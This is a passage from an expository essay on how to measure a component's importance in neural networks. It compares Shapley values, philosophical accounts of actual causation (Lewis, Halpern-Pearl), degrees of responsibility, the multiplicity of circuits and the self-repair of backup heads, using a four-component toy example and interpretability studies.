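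Martin and Haufe (2026) introduced **cc-Shapley values** in *cc-Shapley* to remove a different error. In one example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood sugar test for diabetes. Under ordinary Shapley values, a large breakfast appears to make diabetes less likely, because it could also explain a high reading. Martin and Haufe therefore observe the variable they are scoring but set the other variables by intervention. Setting the blood sugar level breaks its link with breakfast, so breakfast scores zero. The drawback is that the scores no longer have to add up to the total.

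Martin and Haufe also criticise asymmetric values for treating mediators inconsistently. X gets credit if it affects Y through M, but scores zero if Y affects X through M, because the causal order then puts M before X, and X adds nothing once M is known. X helps to predict Y in both cases, and cc-Shapley gives it credit in both. The criticism matters for diagnosis, where symptoms are effects of the disease, but much less for explaining a network's output, since no component comes after the output.

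People also disagree about which ranking a good method should produce. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, test several methods on a source that affects an outcome through a mediator. They require a method to rank the mediator above the source, and they fault causal Shapley values for not always doing so. By that standard, train B should rank above train A, even when A caused the whole delay.

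## View five: ask what actually caused this outcome

A fifth view concerns which events caused train C to leave late on one particular day. The answer can include both delays, and it does not rank the trains.

Philosophers call an event an actual cause if it brought about a particular outcome on a particular occasion. "His smoking caused his cancer" names an actual cause, while "smoking causes cancer" is a general claim. On this view, a component matters on a given run if what it did on that run is an actual cause of the output. The idea seems well suited to a relay and its backup, because nobody disputes that the relay carried the signal and the backup did not. But it is difficult to find a definition of actual cause that gives this answer.

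### The but-for test and chains of dependence

Lawyers often ask whether the outcome would have happened but for the event in question. This is a removal test with a yes-or-no result, and it gives the wrong answer when something else would have caused the same outcome. The puzzle of Suzy and Billy is an example. Collins's *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption* uses a bottle instead of the window. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, but if she had not thrown, Billy would have broken it.

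This is a case of preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and so stops another that would have produced it. Preemption matters for networks because they contain a lot of redundancy. Mueller notes that researchers can prune or compress trained networks without losing much performance, and classifies backup heads as a form of preemption.

David Lewis proposed a solution in 1973, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes. One event depends on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. Event c causes event e if a chain of such dependences leads from c to e, even if e does not depend on c directly. Suzy's rock would not have been halfway to the bottle without her throw. If the rock had vanished at that point, the bottle would have survived, because Billy had already held back. Two steps of dependence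 therefore connect the throw to the broken bottle, and no such chain starts from Billy.

The second step works only if we keep the past as it was. We must not reason that if the rock was missing, Suzy can't have thrown it, so Billy would have thrown his. Interventions in a structural model follow the same rule.

Chains of dependence do not make the relay R a cause in the four-component example. Y does not depend on R, because the backup B takes over, and there is no event between R and Y to serve as a link. Suppose we add a component S that copies R, and Y reads S instead of R. Setting S to 0 now lowers Y to 1, since R is still 1 and keeps B inactive. Y depends on S and S depends on R, so R becomes a cause. Lewis's theory therefore counts R as a cause only if the description includes a step between R and Y. The theory also makes causation transitive, which some philosophers reject because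 of cases such as a hiker who ducks a falling boulder and walks on.

### Late preemption and Lewis's repairs

In a harder version, Billy throws too, but Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle. This is called late preemption because Billy's rock is still on its way when the bottle breaks. If Suzy's rock had vanished at any point in its flight, Billy's would have broken the bottle, so no chain of dependence connects her throw to the result.

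Late preemption differs from overdetermination, in which two or more causes operate at once and each is sufficient. If an arsonist's match and a bolt of lightning both set fire to a forest, and either would have burned it down, neither preempts the other. Lewis thought such cases were a poor test for a theory because people have no clear judgement about them. He tried several ways to account for the clear judgement people do have about Suzy.

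One proposal was to count a bottle breaking a moment later as a different event, so that the actual breaking does depend on Suzy's throw. Lewis rejected this because it creates too many causes. If a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, the pudding the victim ate first would count as a cause of death.

In 1986 Lewis cautiously proposed quasi-dependence instead. If Suzy threw in exactly the same way and Billy were not there, the bottle's breaking would depend on her throw, and the process leading from one to the other would have the same intrinsic character as before. Lewis therefore counts the throw as a cause in the original case too. Of all his proposals, this comes closest to the idea that something matters in itself, because bystanders make no difference to the verdict. It also works for the relay, because Y depends on R when B is not in the system.

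Quasi-dependence fails when a process runs to completion but something else determines the result. Suppose a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers, who obey the senior officer, advance. The sergeant's order reaches them just as it would if the major had stayed silent, so the theory counts it as a cause, even though the soldiers advanced because of the major.

Lewis's last theory, from 2000, replaces dependence with influence. One event influences another if small changes to the first would change whether, when or how the second occurs. If Suzy had thrown a little earlier or harder, the bottle would have broken a little earlier or differently, while small changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. Similarly, what the soldiers do would change with the major's order but not with the sergeant's.

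This theory counts too many things as causes in some cases and too few in others. If rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February, the rain influences the fire, but few people would call it a cause of the fire. The theory misses causes in cases Collins describes, where a backup would have produced exactly the same effect in the same way at the same time. The four-component example is one of them. R can only be 0 or 1, and Y is 4 either way, so R has no influence on Y.

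### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, define actual causes using structural equations. Their definition appeared in 2001 and they revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then simplified it. In all three versions, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions, where X can be one variable or several:

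- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
- **AC2.** Under certain permitted circumstances, changing X would have prevented the outcome.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, this stops "dropping the cigarette and sneezing" from counting as a cause.

The versions differ over which circumstances AC2 permits. The 2001 version has two parts. First, changing X must prevent the outcome under some values of the other variables, which need not be their actual ones. For example, we can suppose that Billy never threw. Second, if we keep those values and return X to x, the outcome must occur, even if we also hold any of the variables on the route from X to the outcome at their actual values.

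A counterexample led to the 2005 revision. One man loads a second man's gun, but the second man does not shoot. A third man shoots the prisoner with his own gun. The 2001 version counts loading the unused gun as a cause of death, because it would have mattered if the second man had shot and the third had not. The revision requires the outcome to occur even if we make only some of these hypothetical changes. If we change only the third man's action, nobody shoots and the prisoner lives, so loading the unused gun no longer counts as a cause.

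The 2015 version drops the second part of AC2 and allows no invented circumstances. It requires a set of other variables W and an alternative value x′ such that

if X is set to x′ and W is frozen at its actual values, the outcome does not occur.

To apply this to the bottle, let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH be 1 if their rocks hit, and BS be 1 if the bottle breaks:

- SH = ST
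- BH = BT × (1 − SH)
- BS = max(SH, BH)

Both children throw, but only Suzy's rock hits the bottle, which shatters. To test whether her throw is a cause, we suppose she doesn't throw while holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock doesn't hit. The bottle then stays intact, so her throw is a cause. To test Billy's throw, we suppose he doesn't throw. Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values, so his throw is not a cause.

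Collins notes that the first test is strange. Suzy has not thrown, Billy's rock is flying accurately at an intact bottle, and we have to imagine that the rock somehow fails to hit.

Urbaniak and colleagues use the same method on a less artificial case. A bank checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else without a check. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and rejected her. If her credit had been good, the bank would have rejected her anyway, so by the but-for test neither her gender nor her credit is a cause. But Alice did not in fact fail a credit check. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender is a cause.

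The 2015 version also changes the verdict on overdetermination. In the forest fire, if we hold the lightning fixed, the fire still occurs without the match, and vice versa, so neither is a cause alone. The two together are a cause, and each is part of it. Under the earlier versions, each is a cause by itself. The newer verdict has the advantage of separating this case from one in which the fire needs both the match and the lightning, where each is a cause by the but-for test. Halpern judges the definitions by how well they handle examples like these, and does not claim to have proved that any of them is the right one.

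### Freezing in the four-component example

Researchers use the same freezing operation as the 2015 definition when they measure direct effects in networks, for instance in path patching. The definition is more flexible, because the outcome only has to depend on the component under some choice of what to freeze. Freezing nothing gives the ordinary removal test, and freezing all the other components gives the test for a direct effect. A component is a cause if it passes either of these tests, or any test that freezes only some of the other components.

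Actual causes need a definite outcome, so take the outcome "Y is at least 3" on the run where both inputs are 1.

| Component | Change | Frozen components | Y after the change | Actual cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 0 | None | 1 | Yes |
| R | 1 to 0 | B at 0 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 0 to 1 | Any choice | 4 | No |
| C | 1 to 0 | Any choice | 3 | No |

The source (A) and the relay (R) both get credit, and the idle backup (B) gets none. None of the four main measures so far gives this result. Removal to zero and intrinsic contribution miss R, the direct effect misses A, and the Shapley value credits B. Some of their variants do give it, including restoring components one at a time and causal Shapley values, but the first compares the run with one in which both inputs are 0, and the second depends on how often each input occurs. The actual-cause verdict uses only the equations and what happened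 on this run.

The verdict depends on the chosen outcome. If the outcome is "Y is exactly 4", C is also a cause, because Y is 3 without it. If the outcome is "Y is at least 1", no component is a cause alone, but A and C together are a cause, and so are R and C together. In a language model, someone would have to decide whether the outcome is the model outputting "Mary" or the logit difference exceeding some threshold.

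Freezing can also give credit where it seems undeserved. Halpern discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin then poisons the coffee, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good, and the victim survives. If we freeze the poisoning and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. Yet the antidote only countered a danger that would not have existed without it.

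Something similar could happen in a network. Janiak and colleagues studied an early head whose output later heads mostly erase. That head would count as a cause if removing it while freezing those later heads changed the model's answer.

Halpern's remedy is to ignore circumstances that are less normal than what actually happened, such as an assassin who adds the poison without the antidote. Applying this remedy strictly to the four-component example would take away R's credit under the 2015 definition, because the test for R requires A to be 1 while R and B are both 0, which never happens in the unaltered system.

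### Degrees of responsibility

An actual cause either exists or does not, so the definition can't say that one cause matters more than another. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility. It is 0 for anything that is not a cause. For a cause it is

1 / (1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that have to change from their actual values before the outcome depends on this one.

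Their example, a vote between two candidates, also shows how responsibility differs from removal scores and Shapley values. Votes for the winner count as yes votes, and removing a voter means turning a yes into a no. For the Shapley value, the players are the yes voters, and the outcome is 1 if the candidate wins and 0 otherwise.

| Result | Single removal | Responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
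| 11–0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| 6–5 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |

In an 11–0 vote, switching one vote doesn't change the winner. If five other voters switch first, the result is 6–5, and any remaining yes voter can change the winner. So k is 5 and each voter's responsibility is 1/6, while the Shapley value divides credit for the victory equally among the eleven voters. In a 6–5 vote, every yes vote is decisive, so k is 0 and each yes voter's responsibility is 1, while the Shapley value divides the credit among the six.

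Responsibilities have no fixed total. They add up to 11/6 in the first vote and 6 in the second. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that they lie between 0 and 1 but do not behave like probabilities. Shapley values are better for dividing a reward, but responsibility better reflects how close the outcome was to depending on each voter. Responsibility can also detect components that single removals miss, such as identical components that decide an output by a large majority.

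In the four-component example, A and R each have a responsibility of 1, while B and C have none. R's responsibility is 1 because B only has to stay at its actual value of 0, and k counts only variables that change. The measure therefore does not distinguish A, on which Y depends outright, from R, on which Y depends only when we freeze the backup, B.

According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), degrees of responsibility roughly match how people assign responsibility in practice. Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the responsibility someone should expect to have, given what they know. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which, the marksman with the loaded rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a blame of 1/10.

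### Producing an outcome, and the outcome's dependence

The philosopher Ned Hall argues that the word "cause" covers two relations. An event can produce an outcome through a process that leads from one to the other, or the outcome can merely depend on the event.

In the original story, Suzy's throw produces the broken bottle, although the breaking does not depend on it. Collins describes a case of the reverse, in which a ball is flying towards a window. Billy runs to catch it, Suzy trips him, and the window breaks. The window would have survived if she had not tripped him, but no process runs from the trip to the glass. Philosophers call this double prevention, because Suzy prevented Billy from preventing the damage.

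On Hall's account, whether one event produces another depends only on the process itself and the laws of nature, but dependence can change with the surroundings. If a third child, Biff, had been ready to push Billy aside anyway, what happens to the window would no longer depend on Suzy's trip, although the trip, the ball and the glass would be the same. Double prevention is therefore a problem for quasi-dependence, and one of the reasons Lewis gave up that idea.

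Under this distinction, an ordinary removal test measures dependence. It gives R a score of 0, although R produced the high value of Y. It can also give a high score to a component that produces nothing directly and only stops another component from interfering. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit do something like this when they keep the name mover heads from attending to "John". If "matters in itself" means producing the outcome, it is closer to Hall's first relation than to anything a single removal can establish.

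Lewis objected that we often neither know nor care which causal relation we have in mind. Pulling the emergency cord stops a train by production if it has vacuum brakes and by double prevention if it has air brakes, but passengers can know that the cord stops the train without knowing how the brakes work. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer notes that a gun's trigger typically works by double prevention, yet nobody doubts that pulling it causes the gun to fire.

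This is a good reply for someone who only wants to stop the train or switch off a behaviour in a network. It is weaker for describing the mechanism, because an engineer who repairs brakes needs to know which kind they are. The Halpern-Pearl definition does not make the distinction either. It counts Suzy's trip as a cause by the but-for test and her throw as a cause by freezing.

### Computing actual causes

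The definition is easy to apply to four components but becomes very hard to apply as the number grows. Testing one head in GPT-2 small might require trying every way of freezing the other 143, about 10⁴³ combinations. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and the earlier versions of the definition are even harder to apply.

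*Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) makes the search faster by working backwards from the outcome. The algorithm first looks for causes among the variables the outcome directly depends on, then replaces each one it finds with that variable's own inputs, and so on. The paper tests it on a model of attackers trying to steal a computer's master key. Finding the full set of causes took an average of 0.02 seconds with two attackers, 0.15 seconds with five and 1.23 seconds with ten, which gave the model more than 100 variables.

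That model is a set of logical equations, not a neural network, and its structure suits the method. The amount of computation in each step depends on how many inputs a variable has. In a transformer, the final logits depend directly on the output of every head and MLP layer, so even the first step would involve all of them.

Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, find exact causes of a neural network's predictions. They combine a trained network with a structural model of how its input features affect one another, where every feature is 0 or 1. In their running example, a network gives a loan applicant a default risk of 0.66, and the bank treats 0.5 or above as high risk. Changing the applicant's high expenses lowers the risk to 0.41, so the expenses are a cause by the but-for test. Changing the negative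 cashflow lowers the risk below 0.5 only if one also holds a third feature, unsecured lending, at its actual value of 0.

To avoid trying every combination separately, their algorithm leaves some features undecided between frozen and free, and calculates upper and lower limits for the network's output across all those possibilities. If the limits show that the prediction always changes, or never does, the algorithm needs no further tests for those combinations. Otherwise it sets one more feature to frozen or free and recalculates the limits.

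With a limit of 180 seconds, the algorithm finished every run with up to 28 features, taking a median of 34.5 seconds at 28. A third of the runs failed at 30 features, and all of them failed at 34. At 20 features, trying every combination took a median of 92.0 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for the new algorithm. A version of Reyd and colleagues' search failed on most runs with 14 features, which shows how much the run time depends on the kind of system.

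The size of the network affected the run time much less than the number of features did. With ten features, the run time hardly changed as the network grew from 96 to 8,160 hidden units. But this is because Strobel and colleagues look for causes only among the input features. Treating hidden units as candidate causes would bring back the exponential search. Their activations are also continuous, so the method for features of 0 and 1 would not apply directly.

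Urbaniak and colleagues give up exact verdicts to handle larger models. Applying the definition exactly means checking whether any choice of frozen variables exposes the dependence. They instead use random samples to estimate a score for how much changing a component matters across many such choices. They prove that, under certain conditions, the true score is above zero exactly when the component is an actual cause. The score can also reflect how unusual the necessary circumstances are. Random sampling may miss the dependence if only a rare choice exposes it, for example when a relay has many backups that would all need to be frozen at once.

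### The choice of variables and values

Actual-cause verdicts also depend on which variables the model includes. In the simplest model of late preemption, the only rule is that the bottle breaks if Suzy or Billy throws. Suzy and Billy have the same role in this model, so no definition that uses only its equations and values can single out Suzy. Distinguishing them requires variables for whose rock hits the bottle. Halpern and Pearl consider this dependence on the model an advantage, because it shifts the argument to which model represents the situation better.

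In the four-component example, suppose someone leaves out B and writes its rule into the output equation:

Y = 3·max(R, A·(1−R)) + C.

This gives the same output as before for every value of A, R and C. But setting R to 0 leaves Y at 4, and there is no longer a B to freeze, so R does not count as a cause. It counts as one only if the description treats its backup as a separate component. A researcher who has not identified the backup may therefore also conclude that the relay is not a cause.

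One proposed rule is that a model is good enough if adding more variables would not change its verdicts. This rule correctly rejects the model without B, but it may be hard to know when to stop adding variables. In the forest fire example, Halpern adds a variable for "burned because of the match alone" and includes it in the equation for the fire. The lightning then becomes a cause, and the match is not even part of one. His verdict on a railway switch also depends on which variables describe the tracks.

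Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on the range of possible values. Suppose one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 definition, only the first company is a cause. Under the earlier versions, the second is also a cause if the first could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if the first's only options were 0 and 100.

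This is a serious problem for attention heads, whose outputs can vary continuously. AC2 requires only that some alternative value would have prevented the outcome. A head could almost always prevent it by writing a large enough vector in favour of "John", even if the head had nothing to do with the choice of "Mary" on the actual run. Nearly every head therefore counts as a cause unless the alternatives are restricted. Restricting them to zero, an average or a value from another prompt avoids this, but the result then depends on the baseline, as in an ordinary removal test.

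## View six: importance has no single measure

Every measure so far depends on choices, such as the baseline or the list of variables. On the sixth view, this dependence is a fact about importance itself, not a fault in the measures. A component is important only relative to an outcome, a contrast (what would have been there instead) and a way of dividing the system into parts. The question "Does the relay matter?" is incomplete until all three are specified, just as "Is Lyon far?" is incomplete without a starting point.

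The five earlier verdicts on the four-component example fit this view well. Both inputs are 1, so Y is 4.

| Measure | Question | A | R | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal to zero | How far would Y fall if someone deleted this component? | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Direct effect | How far would Y fall if nothing else responded? | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | How much does it add on average, over every order of assembly? | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
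| Intrinsic contribution | How much of Y's variation across inputs starts here? | 2.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Actual cause | Did its value bring about a Y of at least 3? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

All five rows follow from the same equations, so two people can disagree about R while agreeing on every fact. Janzing and colleagues proposed one of these measures, but they argue that different notions of causal influence coexist "for good reasons". Their example is the driver of a bank's money van, who could steal the cash. The driver has a large influence on revenue if influence means what an intervention could change. But an economist explaining the bank's revenue would leave the driver out unless such thefts were reasonably likely.

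The contrast also matters for the trains, because whether B deserves blame for waiting depends on whether leaving without A's passengers counts as an option.

Language models provide similar cases. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected twelve neurons with large effects. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons barely changed it. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because those values were nearly the same on every question. How much these neurons matter therefore depends on which values replace their own.

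### Splitting the relay

The dependence on how one divides the system is easiest to see by replacing R with two identical copies:

- R1 = A and R2 = A
- B = A·(1−R1)·(1−R2)
- Y = 3·max(R1, R2, B) + C

The backup now carries the signal only if neither copy does. A, B, C and Y have the same values as before on every input, so the computation is unchanged. R might have been a pair of parallel wires all along, which one person would describe as one relay and another as two.

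| Measure | A | R1 | R2 | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal to zero | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Intrinsic contribution | 2.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Actual cause (2015 version) | Yes | Only with R2 | Only with R1 | No |

R had a direct effect of 3. If we set R1 to 0 and freeze everything else, R2 is still 1 and Y stays at 4, so R1's direct effect is 0. R2's is also 0 for the same reason, so by this measure no component is now involved with the signal.

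In the Shapley calculation, the signal reaches Y once A and at least one of the three carriers (R1, R2 and B) are in place. A adds 3 unless it arrives before all three carriers, as it does in a quarter of the orders, so it averages 2.25. In that quarter, the first carrier to arrive adds the 3, and each carrier is equally likely to be first, so each averages 0.25. B's value has halved and A's has risen, although both behave as before on every input. With ten copies of the relay, A would score 2.75 and each carrier about 0.02.

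Under the 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, changing R1 alone never brings Y below 3, whichever variables we freeze. Changing both copies while freezing B at 0 lowers Y to 1, so the two copies together are a cause and each is only part of it. Under the two earlier versions, each copy is a cause by itself, but its degree of responsibility is 1/2, whereas R's was 1.

Intrinsic contributions do not change, and Janzing and colleagues prove more generally that inserting an exact copy of a component does not change the other components' scores. But their measure still depends on the division, because leaving train A out of the model gives B credit for the delay it inherited from A. Janzing and colleagues consider this appropriate, since a reader who does not know about a document's first author will naturally credit the second with both sections.

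One reply is to score the copies as a group. Setting both to 0 with B frozen lowers Y by 3, just as setting R to 0 did, and treating them as one player restores the old Shapley values. This works only if we already know which components belong together. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and far more groups of three or more.

The problem is worse when researchers have to find the components first. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to split a model's activations into many directions, ideally with one concept each. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, cite a 2025 experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the directions from a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. The components a researcher can ablate therefore depend on the chosen size of the autoencoder.

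### How many circuits fit one behaviour

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether only one explanation of a network meets the usual criteria for a good explanation. They used networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. In a network that computes XOR, they found 85 circuits that reproduce its output without error. These circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each.

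They then worked in the other direction, starting from candidate algorithms and looking for parts of the network that could implement them. A match had to predict the output correctly whenever they replaced part of the network's state with its state on another input. They found 159 perfect matches. For a network trained on images of handwritten digits, they found 3,209 circuits.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the criteria do not identify a unique explanation at any stage. They leave open whether this matters. Someone who only wants to predict and control a network could accept any explanation that lets them do so, but someone who thinks understanding requires a single explanation needs stricter criteria.

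Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found several circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2. They searched for a set of connections that can perform the task with all others set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both chose the right name every time. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

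They explain that the output is a sum of many contributions, and that with so many possible sets of connections, some very different sets have nearly the same sum. Small differences in the sum do not matter as long as the right name still scores highest.

Chen and colleagues also claim that these circuits are all active in normal operation, unlike backups that become active only after an ablation. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because the search selects connections that work when the rest of the network is silent. For example, the smallest circuit they found has three connections, which lead from the input through the first MLP layer and head 10.7 to the output, and it chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. But head 10.7 is a negative name mover, so it lowers the logits of names it attends to. With its queries and keys cut off, the head should attend equally to every position,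 so it probably lowers "John" more than "Mary" because "John" occurs twice, which is not how the full network uses the head.

Removing connections from this group of three in the full model gave results like those for the split relay. Cutting any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while cutting any two lowered it to about 31%. But the three cannot simply be copies of one another, because they lie in sequence along a single path.

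The number of groups of components that can change an answer also depends on how close the answer was to changing. Yavuz tested this with questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying the values of twelve neurons from a run on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" usually moved the model's preference from Scar to Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve, and counted only the cases in which the full set changed the preferred answer. Two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original preference was weak, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was strong. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs further testing.

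### Different circuits, same mechanism?

Two circuits can have different parts and still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models for the task of repeating a sequence from earlier in the prompt. The circuits differed according to how common the tokens were. But connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range still gave 81–97% of their benefit on the other ranges. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions gave nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

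Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

Even so, their results depended on the unit of analysis. Accuracy rose by as much as 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing connection of the components in the core common to all five conditions, instead of only the selected connections.

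*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) argues that the differences between circuits are more serious than this. Mahale varied seven choices, including the metric and the type of ablation, while searching for an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. A fixed rule turned each of the 7,561 usable results into a statement about whether the circuit lies mainly in early, middle or late layers, and how many components it has. Two statements chosen at random differed 73.2% of the time, and 59.4% of the time if both analyses used the same metric. When Mahale compared only the layers, and only between circuits of equal size, the statements still differed 27.1% of the time.

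Mahale also argues that the circuits are not interchangeable, because their agreement about which prompts they answer correctly is barely above chance. This argument is less convincing. The smallest circuits chose the right name only about half the time, so they barely performed the task. The largest were right on about 95% of prompts and agreed on 92%, but scattered errors would produce that result even if the circuits shared a mechanism. Mahale's study is better evidence against relying on one analysis to locate a mechanism than against the existence of a common mechanism.

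### A measure for each purpose

The reason for asking whether a component matters can determine which measure to use. Someone who wants to delete R to save computation needs its removal score of 0. If the planned edit would set R to some other value, that value is the right baseline. Shapley values suit decisions about which components to protect from failure. Blaming a component for one bad output requires showing that it was an actual cause and deciding what it could have done instead.

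Someone who wants to know how the signal travelled on an ordinary run should freeze components or trace paths. No single score is enough for prediction. Removal scores, for example, do not show what happens if R and B both fail.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept that the best explanation depends on what it is for and how precise it has to be. But they don't consider all explanations with the right output equally good, because an explanation should also match the network's intermediate steps. This would rule out the three-connection circuit if the circuit reaches the right name by a shortcut that the full network does not use.

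Stricter tests can narrow the choice without leaving a single answer. In a toy network in the blog post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, several circuits scored perfectly on tests of whether they produced the behaviour and whether disrupting them stopped it. One set of components then scored best on tests of the rest of the network, but circuits that connected those components differently remained tied.

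Lin and Liu recommend that researchers state their causal claim, list the assumptions behind it and test at least one of them. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on such assumptions. Their sample was small and not random, but the advice does not depend on how common the omission is.

These replies refute the claim that any measure is as good as any other. Each measure gives a definite result once someone has fixed the outcome, the contrast and the division into parts. The purpose of measuring often fixes the outcome and the contrast. When the purpose is to make an edit, it also fixes the division, because the relevant parts are those the editor can change separately.

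The scepticism is more defensible when the purpose is to locate a mechanism, because the researcher is still trying to find the mechanism's parts. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction, and therefore allows one circuit to have several interpretations. If R is a pair of parallel wires, a description with one relay and another with two both match the system at every step but give different direct effects.

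## Does a silent backup matter?

A backup contributes little or nothing while the network is intact, but the behaviour may depend on it entirely once another component fails. It can also hide the other component's importance. In the four-component example, removing either the relay R or the backup B alone leaves the output Y unchanged.

People disagree about whether a component that does nothing on ordinary runs belongs in an account of how the network works. They also disagree about whether backups are in fact inactive on ordinary runs, since a component that seems to start compensating after an ablation may have been active all along. Two papers from 2026 disagree on this second point, and how important we should consider a backup depends partly on which is right.

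### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

In 2022, Wang and colleagues identified eight backup name movers in the IOI circuit by ablating the three name movers. They suspected that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. The model followed the design of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing that layer's output with its output from other prompts.

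They compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred token with the total effect of ablating that layer. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer also deprives later layers of information they use.

The gap had two sources. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 raise the right answer's logit more. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. The other source was late MLP layers that normally lower the preferred token's logit, which lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from the MLP layers, so most of the repair there came from weaker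 suppression.

These results show that self-repair does not require dropout, though dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor networks that still work without them.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from one task to varied text. They found that self-repair was noisy and probably had no single mechanism. Part of it comes from the final layer norm, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a large contribution can shrink the stream, so the division leaves the other contributions larger. Another part comes from a few MLP neurons that normally subtract some of what a head wrote, and subtract less when that head is removed.

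### Two ways to hide a component's importance

McGrath and colleagues use two small equations to show how different mechanisms can produce the same ablation result. In both, the output is y = x + f, where f depends on x, and x normally has the value u.

- **Erasure:** f = −x.
- **Self-repair:** f = 0 if x has its normal value u, and f = u otherwise.

Setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged under both erasure and self-repair. With erasure, f cancels x on every run, while with self-repair, f does nothing until someone interferes with x.

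The backup B in the four-component example is a self-repair backup. For comparison, suppose we replace it with a suppressor K, where K = R and Y = 3·R − K + C. K subtracts a third of what R contributes. When both inputs are 1, the two systems behave as follows.

| | With backup B | With suppressor K |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in Y when we remove R | 0 | 2 |
| Fall in Y when we remove R and freeze B or K | 3 | 3 |
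| Effect on Y of removing B or K while R is in place | 0 | +1 |
| Effect on Y of removing B or K once R is gone | −3 | 0 |

In both systems, removing R alone understates its direct effect, and freezing recovers the full effect of 3. But when R fails, B becomes important, whereas K stops having any effect. Researchers in 2026 disagree mainly about which of these patterns real networks follow.

### Removing the main components first

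Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for backups by removing the main components before testing the others. Someone has to supply the set S of main components. The method, which they call CoAx, then ablates every other head u twice, once in the intact network and once with S already ablated. Its score is the growth in u's effect:

score(u) = E(z_S − z_{S and u}) − E(z_intact − z_u).

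Each z is the list of logits after ablating the components in its subscript. E measures the size of a change in the logits as the variance of the change across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probability for each token and averaged over prompts.

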